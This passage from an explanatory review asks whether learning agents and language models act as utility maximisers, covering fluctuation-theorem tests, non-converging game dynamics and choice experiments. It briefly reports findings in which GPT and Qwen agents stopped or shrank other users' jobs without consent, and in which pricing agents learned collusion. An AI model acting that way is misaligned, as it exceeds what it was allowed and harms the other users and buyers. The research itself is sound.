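- its starting policy gives every option some probability
- in any fixed environment, it could eventually get from any option to any other.

The last of these guarantees that each environment has exactly one *stationary* policy, meaning one that more time in that environment would leave unchanged. Crooks' theorem, in the form given here, needs two further conditions:

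- *detailed balance*: in equilibrium, the agent switches from x to y as often as from y to x
- the starting policy is stationary for the environment in which the agent takes its first step.

A program that bought three tickets in strict rotation would violate detailed balance. It would buy each ticket a third of the time, but a record of its purchases read backwards would show the opposite rotation. Jarzynski's equality could still hold for it, because the equality doesn't require detailed balance.

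Hack and colleagues give an example in which the theorem fails without the condition on the starting policy. An agent chooses among three options with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the utilities of the last two options swap before its only step. The reverse process starts out adapted to the one environment it will face, so its utilities never change and its gain is always zero. The forward process has zero gain only half the time, but the theorem requires zero gain to be equally likely in both processes. Experimenters can avoid the problem by leaving the agent in the starting environment for a while before they change anything.

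None of these conditions involves a utility function. Hack and colleagues define the utilities from the chain, as (1/β) ln p(x) plus a constant, where p is the stationary policy. Any system that meets the conditions will therefore satisfy the equality for utilities that an observer infers from its settled behaviour. As with the twitching robot, the claim has content only if the observer obtains the utility function independently of that behaviour.

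A successful test also would not show that an agent weighs up its options. For example, a person aiming at a target might correct a fixed share of the last error each time, with some normally distributed noise. This rule satisfies the continuous versions of all the conditions, with a utility that falls with the square of the error, although the person never compares two options. The relations therefore bear on the descriptive claim, which they extend from where behaviour settles to how it gets there.

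Grau-Moya and colleagues also assume that β stays constant and that the agent's actions do not affect how the utilities change. The second assumption fails if a program buys so many tickets that it pushes up fares. It also fails if other learners respond to the agent, in which case the agent may never settle.

### The rotated-cursor experiment

Physicists have confirmed the relations in several systems, including RNA molecules that they unfolded and refolded. Hack describes an experiment on human movement as the first test outside physics. In that experiment, reported in *Thermodynamic fluctuation theorems govern human sensorimotor learning* (Hack, Lindig-Leon and colleagues, 2023), ten people, three of them co-authors, steered a cursor to a target by moving a handle they could not see. The software rotated the cursor's path relative to the hand, so participants had to aim to one side to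 hit the target.

After 100 trials without rotation, each person completed 20 cycles of 66 trials. In the first 25 trials of a cycle, the rotation rose in steps of 5 degrees to 20 degrees, stayed there for five trials, fell to −20 degrees, stayed there for five trials and returned to zero. Eight trials without rotation followed, then the same 25 rotations in reverse order, then eight more trials without rotation. On average, people aimed differently under the same rotation depending on the order of the rotations, an effect called hysteresis, as one would expect if they lagged behind the changes.

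To test the equations, Hack and colleagues needed a loss function, which is a utility function with the sign reversed. They used

loss = 1 − e^(−(x − θ − b)²),

where x is the direction of the response in degrees, θ is the rotation and b is a personal bias. An error of 1 degree has a loss of 0.63 and an error of 2 degrees a loss of 0.98, so the function barely distinguishes an error of 5 degrees from one of 15. The *driving error* of a run is the total change in loss that the changing rotations cause while the person's aim stays where it was. Someone who is exactly on target when the rotation changes by 5 degrees adds 1 to it. Since each run starts and ends without rotation, ΔF is zero. Jarzynski's equality then predicts that the average of e^(−β × driving error) is 1 for every participant, whatever their β.

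Hack and colleagues estimated a confidence interval for this average by resampling each person's 20 forward runs:

| Participant | Adapted at least halfway | Confidence interval | Contains 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.03 to 48.59 | yes |
| 2 | yes | 0.03 to 137.58 | yes |
| 3 | yes | 0.01 to 3.63 | yes |
| 4 | yes | 0.49 to 63.48 | yes |
| 5 | yes | 0.46 to 1.37 | yes |
| 6 | yes | 0.04 to 3.75 | yes |
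| 7 | yes | 0.01 to 0.50 | no |
| 8 | no | 1.98 to 518,130.21 | no |
| 9 | no | 0.76 to 77.24 | yes |
| 10 | no | 0.26 to 48,758.33 | yes |

The predicted value, 1, lies inside eight of the ten intervals. The analysis does not produce this agreement automatically. When Hack and colleagues repeated it with a loss function that makes the target region undesirable, only two intervals contained 1. When they instead shuffled the order of the responses, an average of 2.33 intervals did.

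The evidence is still weak, mainly because many of the intervals are so wide. Participant 2's interval is consistent with any average from 0.03 to 138. When Hack and colleagues simulated an ideal agent for the same number of cycles, its interval ran from 0.48 to 1.64, and only participant 5's is similar. Wide intervals make the test easy to pass, and two of the three people who adapted poorly passed it, while participant 7, who adapted well, failed.

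Crooks' theorem separated the groups better. The results of the seven people who adapted at least halfway followed the predicted trend, and for several of them the prediction lay within or near the 99 per cent confidence bounds over much of the range. The results of the other three people fitted the prediction badly.

The loss function and its parameters also need care. The function's general shape came from earlier research on how people point at targets. Hack and colleagues estimated each person's bias and β from the 100 trials before any rotation. This was good practice, because the theory claims that a β measured in settled behaviour also governs behaviour during adaptation. But results in the appendix to the preprint, Hack, Lindig-Leon and colleagues (2022), give reason to doubt that it did so in this experiment. In a check that used the same parameters for everyone, the average distance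 between the data and Crooks' prediction was 0.53 with β = 1 and no bias, but 5.02 with β = 4, which is close to the values estimated from the settled trials. The distance rose steadily as more of the absurd loss function was mixed in, reaching 11.68 when it replaced the original entirely.

People's lagging behaviour was thus less sharply tuned to the loss than their settled behaviour suggested. Estimating a probability curve from 20 values requires smoothing, which flattens the predicted relation and may account for some of the difference. More cycles per person would help to test this explanation.

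The controls also leave many rival explanations open, because a shuffled record and a loss function that penalises success are easy to beat. Comparison with other plausible models of how people correct their aim would be a harder test. Hack and colleagues regard it as an open question which model best describes human adaptation and whether that model satisfies detailed balance. They also expect the Markov assumption to fail in more complex tasks, where people learn how to learn.

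### Artificial learners

Artificial agents should be easier to test than people because they can repeat a task thousands of times. In a simulation of the cursor task, the results followed Crooks' prediction closely after 1,000 cycles. However, the simulated agent used the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a sampling method that satisfies detailed balance by design. Such simulations check the mathematics and show how much data a test needs, but they are not evidence about trained systems.

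As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of Jarzynski's equality or Crooks' theorem on a trained artificial agent in a changing environment, though recent work has examined some of the elements separately.

*Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) proposes that transitions between states in agents built on language models satisfy detailed balance. It tests this on two quite different agents, one of which generates words under constraints using GPT-5 nano. It also describes an agent built to violate the condition, which shows that the proposal is not trivially true. Crooks' theorem requires detailed balance, but the condition concerns behaviour in a fixed environment, so these tests do not measure what happens when an agent lags behind a changing one.

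*Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents* (2026) introduces a test for hysteresis in which an agent's observations are noisy in one zone and clear in another, and the two zones swap every 40 steps. The test compares how one of the agent's internal variables changes after a swap in each direction. The design resembles that of the cursor experiment, but it measures the shape of the variable's path rather than the utility lost.

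*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) builds hysteresis into language-model agents by giving them an explicit emotional state. It measures the hysteresis as the area between an agent's path during a decline and its path during recovery. The area was zero for an agent without such a state, 4.36 for one whose state persisted from step to step, and 21.19 for one whose state also had strong momentum. Designers can evidently add as much hysteresis as they like, but these figures don't measure how much a trained agent would have without the added state.

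The cause of apparent hysteresis can also be hard to identify. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed two sentences in an agent's description of itself, let it accumulate 50 items of memory, and then restored the original description. The agent's answers did not return to what they had been. The memories may have carried the change forward, which would be genuine hysteresis. But changing the two sentences had already altered the wording of the answers greatly, giving an edit distance from the originals of 0.73 to 0.77, and adding the memories raised this only to between 0.75 and 0.83. The researchers acknowledge that any disturbance to the context might have had a similar effect. A comparison with 50 irrelevant memories could help distinguish these explanations.

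Engineers are trying to reduce the lag. Agents often keep written reflections on past tasks and consult them later, but these go out of date when the tasks change. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026), by researchers at Meta, describes a method called ReHarness, which uses the outcome of each task to revise the reflections that the agent consulted for it. Across three benchmarks and three language models, agents using ReHarness outperformed agents with ordinary memory, and the method corrected outdated lessons after the tasks had shifted. Because the study compares methods with each other, it doesn't establish how far the best agent fell short of the performance it could have reached with full adaptation, which dissipated utility would measure.

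Memory also makes the theorems difficult to apply to language-model agents. If the agent's state is only its latest action, the Markov condition fails, because its notes and earlier conversation also influence the next action. Including the whole transcript in the state satisfies the condition, but the transcript only grows, so the agent can never return to an earlier state and has no stationary policy.

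An experimenter could get around this by giving the agent a memory of fixed size and counting its contents as part of the state. A task with known scores would supply the utility function in advance. After measuring β in settled behaviour, they could run a series of changes forwards and backwards a few thousand times, at several speeds, and compare the utility lost with the prediction. The cursor experiment had only 20 runs in each direction, too few to show convincingly that one value of β fits both settled and lagging behaviour.

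## Learning agents that never settle when they interact

When several agents learn at once, each is part of the environment the others are adapting to. Economists usually predict the behaviour of such a group with a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. A strategy may be *mixed*, meaning the player picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

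Economists expect maximisers to reach an equilibrium because, at any other outcome, at least one player could do better by changing strategy, and a maximiser would change. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues sum up this informal defence as "the players will eventually get there" in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023). But the argument only shows that maximisers would not stay at any other outcome, and their changes need not lead towards an equilibrium.

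### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players, Row and Column, each show heads or tails. Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If either player favours one side, the other can profit from it, so in the only equilibrium each shows heads with probability one half.

Neither player has a reason of its own to keep to this equilibrium. When Column shows heads half the time, Row earns the same on average whatever it does. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), which tests language models on an uneven version of the game, points out that each player's equilibrium probabilities depend on the opponent's incentives. If Row's prize for matching on heads rose from 1 to 3, Row would still show heads half the time in equilibrium, but Column would show heads only a third of the time.

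Now suppose that both players learn. Let x be the probability that Row shows heads and y the probability that Column does. Under *replicator* learning, each player continuously shifts probability towards whichever action currently earns more than its average:

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

These equations keep the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) constant, because whenever x(1 − x) or y(1 − y) grows, the other shrinks in proportion. If play starts at x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, the product stays at 0.04. It is 0.0625 at the equilibrium, so play never gets there. Column moves towards tails to exploit Row's heads, Row follows Column towards tails, and Column then switches back to heads. Play repeats this cycle in a closed loop, with both probabilities ranging from 0.2 to 0.8.

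Each player always moves towards its own better option, yet the pair keeps returning to where it started. No function of their joint behaviour can keep rising around a loop, so the pair as a whole is not maximising any function, although each player has its own utility function. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) prove in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* that this is typical of a broad family of learning rules in zero-sum games (games in which one side's gain is the other's loss). If the game has an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its start infinitely often, even if the players use different rules from the family.

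Software usually learns in separate steps. Under *multiplicative weights*, a player applies the exponential choice rule of the free-energy model after every round, with its current behaviour as the prior and a step size, ε, as the inverse temperature. Take ε = 0.25 and the same starting point. Column expects −0.6 from heads and 0.6 from tails, so its new probability of heads is

0.5e^(−0.15) / (0.5e^(−0.15) + 0.5e^(0.15)) = 0.426.

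Row expects 0 from either side and stays at 0.8. Further steps give:

| Step | Row's heads (x) | Column's heads (y) | x(1 − x)y(1 − y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.040 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.033 |
| 15 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.027 |
| 23 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.021 |
| 31 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.015 |

After one lap Row favours heads again, but more strongly than before. Someone walking round a circle in straight steps drifts outwards in the same way, because each step follows the tangent and ends slightly outside the circle. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that play moves away from equilibria that use every action. Cheung proved this independently in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, and also showed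 that smaller steps only slow the drift.

The average probabilities stay much closer to one half than the probabilities in individual rounds. Over the 31 rounds before the last row of the table, Row shows heads with an average probability of 0.498 and Column with 0.541. The learning rule keeps these averages close to one half. Each round adds 2ε(2y − 1) to Row's log odds of heads, so a lasting bias in Column's play would push Row's log odds steadily in one direction, and Column would then react. Row's log odds rose from 1.39 to 2.66 over these rounds. Dividing the rise by 0.5 × 31 gives an average of 0.08 for 2y − 1, which matches Column's average of 0.541. With a fixed step size, the standard proofs guarantee only that the averages end up near the equilibrium. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* notes that a small enough step brings them as close as one likes, but the averages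 still don't help someone betting on the next coin.

A small change to the learning rule can stop the spiral. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) show in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that an "optimistic" version of multiplicative weights, which uses the last two rounds to anticipate the next, does settle in zero-sum games. The endless motion therefore results from particular learning rules, but it remains to be seen whether any rule settles in every game.

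### Is there a rule that always works?

A learning rule is *uncoupled* if a player adjusts to its own payoffs and to what the others do, but not to the others' payoffs. Almost any realistic learner fits this description. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that no smooth uncoupled rule leads to equilibrium in every game, even when only games with a single equilibrium are considered.

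Hart and Mas-Colell give an example with three players in a circle, each with two actions, where each player earns 1 by choosing differently from the next. In equilibrium, all of them pick each action half the time. Suppose a learning rule converged to equilibrium in this game and in every slightly different one. If Player 1 shifts to playing one action 51 per cent of the time and the others stay at 50, the result is the equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which only Player 3's payoffs have changed. In that game, Player 1 must stay at 51 per cent. But Player 1's rule does not depend on Player 3's payoffs, so Player 1 must also stay at 51 per cent in the original game. By the same reasoning, none of the players corrects its own deviation. Hart and Mas-Colell show that some small deviations must then grow, which contradicts the assumption that the rule converges.

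The theorem assumes nothing about how well the learners respond to incentives, so it applies to capable learners too. It does not rule out learners settling in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where a player can work out the opponent's payoffs from their own.

Learning can also be chaotic. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated two replicator learners playing rock-paper-scissors, where one player gained from each tie what the other lost. When this amount was zero, play followed regular loops. When it was 0.25, some starting points still led to regular loops but others led to chaos. In the most chaotic case, the gap between two almost identical histories grew by a factor of e about every 20 units of time. At that rate, an observer who measured the players' strategies to within one part in a million could no longer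 predict them after roughly 280 units.

Despite the chaos, these players' payoffs still averaged what they would have earned in equilibrium. This is a special feature of zero-sum games. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes chaos among agents with strongly aligned interests, who do worse on average than in equilibrium because they persistently miscoordinate over common resources. Larger groups seem less likely to settle. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) studied complicated games with random payoffs and found that the range of conditions under which learning converges shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

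Milionis and colleagues drop the requirement that rules be uncoupled. They ask for a rule that keeps play at an equilibrium once it is there, and otherwise always reduces some measure of its distance from equilibrium. This is close to asking for an optimisation principle for the whole group. They prove that in some games no deterministic rule meets both conditions. In their example, a game between two players with three actions each, the equilibria form a closed loop. A continuous rule cannot draw the whole space of strategies steadily onto that loop, because the loop has a hole and the space does not.

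That game depends on a numerical coincidence in its payoffs, and almost all games lack such coincidences. For games without them, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that works, which is to compute an equilibrium and move directly toward it. But finding an equilibrium, even with two players, is complete for a class of problems called PPAD, so a fast general method would also solve every other problem in the class quickly. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

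Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, therefore locate the obstacle in computation rather than geometry. They conjecture that any rule that always converges must have steps that are impractical to compute, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently. They prove results of this kind for two families of rules and show why the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle the general case. The theorems do not rule out random search, which eventually finds an approximate equilibrium but can take exponentially long. For machines with limited computation, then, convergence to Nash equilibrium is a reasonable forecast in small or specially structured games but a poor default assumption in others.

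### What learners do reach

Defenders of equilibrium can appeal to a weaker notion, the *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions under which no player would gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action. Some learning agents approach the set of these equilibria when they play each other. An agent's *regret* is the average amount by which the best single action, chosen in hindsight, would have beaten what the agent did. A *no-regret* learner is one whose regret shrinks to zero or below, whatever the others do. Multiplicative weights achieves this if its steps shrink at a suitable rate. When every player is a no-regret learner, the long-run record of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

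This convergence result holds in every finite game. In two-player zero-sum games, it also implies that the average strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In other games, it can permit very odd behaviour. Suppose two programs each earn 10 if they send their users to the same one of two meeting points and 0 otherwise, and either can also pay a pointless fee of 1. If they alternate in step between north and south and always pay the fee, each earns 9 per round. If one program switched to always choosing north without the fee, it would earn 10 half the time, or 5 on average. Neither program has any regret, although both waste money in every round. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a proof by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

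An agent using multiplicative weights would stop paying the fee, because the odds of paying it fall by the same factor every round. But an observer needs to know the learning rule to predict that. An observer who knows only that the agents have no regret can give a lower bound on each agent's average payoff, but cannot predict what any of them will do next, which of many equilibria their record of play will approach, or whether the group will do well.

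### Language models in games

Language models don't usually update their weights during a game, but they can adapt by reading earlier rounds in their context. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves a more positive result for such agents. If they predict their opponents well enough from past play and respond well to those predictions, their behaviour in an endlessly repeated game eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium along the path that play actually takes. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, which concern fixed rules that must work from every starting point. The theorem applies to real models only to the extent that they meet its conditions on learning.

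Reaching equilibrium may leave every agent worse off than cooperating would. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best reply to any move, and *CoopEval* (2026) finds that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas of this type. In doing so, they correctly maximise their own payoffs. Of the four remedies *CoopEval* compares, binding contracts and third-party mediators worked best. Both change which action maximises each agent's payoff, and both became more effective under evolutionary pressure to maximise individual payoffs.

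Regulators fear cooperation between pricing agents. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts earlier findings that Q-learning programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level in repeated markets, though they often need long training. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per period at a high price and 4 if they compete, and a seller who undercuts earns 18 once before competition sets in permanently. With discount factor γ, keeping the price high is worth 10/(1 − γ) and undercutting is worth 18 + 4γ/(1 − γ), so the high price lasts only if both sellers are patient enough to have a γ of at least 8/14, or about 0.57. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) derives a similar prediction, that differences in patience undermine collusion, and pairs the theory with simulated sellers based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

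Other losses arise because copies of a model tend to make similar choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services over several rounds, with 24 groups in each condition. At most eight requests per group could succeed. If all nine agents chose independently, using the same optimal probability, an average of 7.40 requests would succeed. Those figures would fit, for example, one service with room for six requests and another with room for two, if each agent picked the larger with a probability of about 0.74. If all nine reasoned the same way and picked the larger service, only six requests would succeed.

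Groups of agents from all five models left capacity unused after seeing a shared record of successes. The researchers then added random numbers to the prompts. In two of the models, agents with different numbers did markedly better as a group than agents who all saw the same number, although the overall share of requests to each service hardly changed. The unused capacity reflects poor coordination more than greed. When all the agents crowd into one service, some would gain by going elsewhere, but identical agents with identical information have no way to decide which of them should go.

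### Separate agents for separate users

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, test something closer to ordinary use. They built 77 scenarios in which several people's requests compete for a shared resource, and compared a team, in which each user has their own agent and the agents can exchange messages, with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share a budget of computing tokens too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers share the machines that test code before a release. In a third, urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic. The scores below are percentages of the best achievable value, or, for the clinic, of cases where the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked whoever gave up the slot:

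| Setting | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Code release | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |

In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as teams did.

The agents had no shared goal, so a low group score could come from agents that each served their own user perfectly. One way to rule that out would be to check whether an agent could have done better for its user while the others behaved as before. Paliskara and colleagues score the group and don't measure this directly, but much of the behaviour they describe looks like agents failing their own users. With the token budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 per cent in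 teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Successful individual maximisers would more likely have raced to use the budget, since an agent that never submits a job usually gets its user nothing.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, as judged by a Claude model whose judgements the researchers did not check against human ones. This interference, which looks like the agents' most selfish behaviour, did not explain the low scores either, because runs with it usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

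In the clinic, agents often offered a later date or a place on a waiting list instead of a same-day appointment. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to stop doing this and gave them other instructions, such as to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, above both coordinators. The calendar and the patients' needs had not changed, so better options for the agents' own patients had already been available.

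The personal assistants are harder to classify. The relevant request had nearly always been sent to the agent that placed the final order, but it was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed runs, while retrying fixed 46 per cent. However, an agent that orders too early may still have got its own user what they wanted.

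Some of the shortfall has nothing to do with interaction, since even the coordinators reached only 64 and 32 per cent of the optimum with the token budget. Some of it also reflects the fact that no agent had the job of putting the most valuable work first. Teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator when they were given a lead agent that had this job and no user of its own.

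## Choice experiments on language models

Choice experiments are the most direct test of the descriptive claim that language models behave as utility maximisers. Experimenters offer one model a series of options, record its choices, and check whether any utility function fits them. They test the model alone because in a team it reacts to the other agents, so its behaviour there is poor evidence of whether it has consistent preferences of its own.

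### Testing a record of purchases

The classic version comes from the economics of shopping. Suppose an office program has £10 a day to spend on coffees and pastries. On Monday a coffee costs £1 and a pastry £2, and the program buys two coffees and four pastries. On Tuesday the prices are the other way round, and it buys four coffees and two pastries. The two bundles cost:

| | Monday's prices | Tuesday's prices |
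|---|---|---|
| 2 coffees, 4 pastries | £10 (bought) | £8 |
| 4 coffees, 2 pastries | £8 | £10 (bought) |

On Monday the program could have bought Tuesday's bundle and spent the remaining £2 on more coffee. If it always prefers more to less, its choice that day reveals that it strictly prefers Monday's bundle. Its choice on Tuesday reveals the opposite preference. No utility function can represent both choices, because it would have to give each bundle a larger number than the other.

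The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* (GARP) rules out such contradictions. A purchase reveals a preference for the chosen bundle over every bundle that cost no more. If a buyer's purchases reveal a preference for x over y, directly or through a chain of such preferences, GARP requires that the buyer never bought y when x was cheaper. Afriat's theorem (1967) states that a record of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when there is a utility function, rising with the amount of each good, for which every chosen bundle has the highest utility the budget allowed.

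To apply the theorem, one looks for two numbers for each purchase t: a utility uₜ and a positive value λₜ for an extra pound on that occasion. For every pair of purchases s and t, they must satisfy

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle s at t's prices − amount spent at t).

In the example, the bracket is 8 − 10 = −2 in both directions. Each bundle would need a lower utility than the other, so no such numbers exist.

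The *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI) measures how serious a violation is. For a given fraction e, an alternative counts as affordable only if it cost at most e times the budget. The CCEI is the largest e at which the record passes, or the limit of such values if there is no largest, so a consistent record scores 1. Here each rejected bundle cost 8 out of 10, so the contradiction disappears once e drops below 0.8, and the index is 0.8.

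Andrews points out that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if an alternative cost exactly the whole budget. Andrews also proves that drawing prices at random avoids this problem when the buyer spends everything. Other indices measure how much money a trader could extract. In the example, a trader could buy each bundle on the day it costs £8 and sell it to the program on the day the program pays £10 for it, making £4 on £20 of sales. But these indices can jump when a purchase changes only slightly.

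A high score also means little if the test is easy. A buyer that divided its £10 at random would pass this two-day test eight times in nine, because its choices conflict only if each day's choice falls in the third of that day's budget line that was also affordable on the other day. And a buyer that spends half its money on each good, whatever the prices, never violates GARP.

Andrews recounts that Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four domains: risk, time, sharing with others, and food. Its average consistency index was above 0.997 in each, higher than people score in comparable experiments. But every task involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets. The result showed that a language model could make consistent spending choices, which it could have done by following a simple rule.

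### Five hundred outcomes in pairs

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on a much wider range of choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded the share of answers that favoured each outcome.

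In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle. If a model chose at random between the two outcomes in every pair, a quarter of the triples would form one.

The researchers then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the predicted share of answers that favour x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

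where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are one half, the model should pick x 84 per cent of the time. These predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also valued a gamble at closer to the average utility of its outcomes, even when they had to estimate the odds themselves, as with an election. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

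Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though asking the model directly might produce a denial of any such preference. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems that become more coherent as models get larger.

### Replications and a harder test

The basic finding has held up in newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted the same kind of utility function to seven of them in four domains, and it correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting.

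Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, also found fewer cycles in more capable models. They tested 20 models on pairs of questions, mostly from the website Quora, and each model had to answer the question it picked. The correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67. But some models strongly favoured either the first or the second option listed, which can itself create cycles. Without these models, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions. For a second set of choices, between tasks from real occupations, it was −0.25 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

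Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all models included, because incoherent choices count as incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for the descriptive claim, but part of the apparent growth in coherence may come from more capable models being less affected by the position of the options, rather than having more consistent preferences among the tasks.

The main challenge comes from Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), who argue in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of answers is too easy, and that genuine preferences should extend sensibly to new cases. A traveller who prefers a window seat to an aisle seat, and a window seat with a table to one without, should not prefer the aisle seat to the window seat with a table.

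To test this, they took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They checked the ladders for ambiguity and kept 100. The model then chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. Against the same rival, it should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. The seven win rates against each rival form a curve, which passes if it never falls as the versions improve.

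On average, 59.5 per cent of the curves passed. When the models compared two versions directly, their choices matched the ladders 97.3 per cent of the time on average. So the reversals conflict with the models' own direct comparisons, and an odd ladder can't explain most of them.

This pass rate is less bad than it sounds, because a curve has six steps and a single dip fails it. If each step independently had about an 8 per cent chance of dipping, about 60 per cent of curves would pass. Most curves rose overall, and a version's position on its ladder helped predict choices the researchers had held back.

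The test also has a loophole, because a flat curve passes. The table compares the pass rate with the share of curves that had a statistically clear upward trend, for models that the researchers tested both with and without written reasoning:

| Model | Curves that never fall: reasoning off | on | Clear upward trend: reasoning off | on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
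| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate and the fewest clear trends. Its win rates hardly changed along the ladders. A model may rightly prefer some rival outcome to all seven versions, so flat win rates are not necessarily a fault, but they make the test easy to pass. Reasoning raised the pass rate in five of the six models and lowered the share of clear trends in all six. It may have made the models more decisive as well as more consistent.

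Ajayi and colleagues found that performance did not improve steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. The researchers note that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Newer models have overtaken all of these models.

The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 are usually far apart in utility, so a little inconsistency rarely produces a cycle. Neighbouring versions on a ladder are close in utility, so the same inconsistency shows up as a dip. A utility function therefore describes the models' broad priorities well and their close decisions less well.

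### Reasoning, risk and mood

Reasoning also improved compliance with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in *Sparks of Rationality*. The researchers judged that models answering without reasoning were too inconsistent for their utilities to be worth estimating, and studied a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in detail. When choosing between a certain sum and a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout exceeded the certain sum. Its utility rose almost linearly with money, and it weighted outcomes by their stated probabilities.

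Qwen's other choices fitted the theory less well. The model preferred a gamble with known even odds to one with unknown odds. One such choice is compatible with Savage's theory, since the model might assign the unknown gamble a lower chance of winning. If it still avoided that gamble after the winning and losing results were swapped, no single set of probabilities would fit both choices. It also named lower prices for selling objects than for buying them, the reverse of the usual human pattern. People who ask more than they would pay trade less. A model that acted on Qwen's prices would be open to a money pump, because a trader could sell it an object and buy it back for less.

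The utility function also changed with the prompt. When the researchers told the model to feel afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When they told it to feel angry, it gambled more, even when the gamble would lose on average. Emotional prompts lowered compliance with the axioms only modestly. A model's choices can therefore be fairly consistent under each prompt even though no single utility function describes them across all prompts.

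### Reading output scores as utilities

With people, economists infer the strength of a preference from repeated choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* takes a shortcut. A language model computes a score for each possible token and turns the scores into probabilities by the exponential choice rule of the free-energy model. At a temperature of 1, it follows that

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = score of A − score of B.

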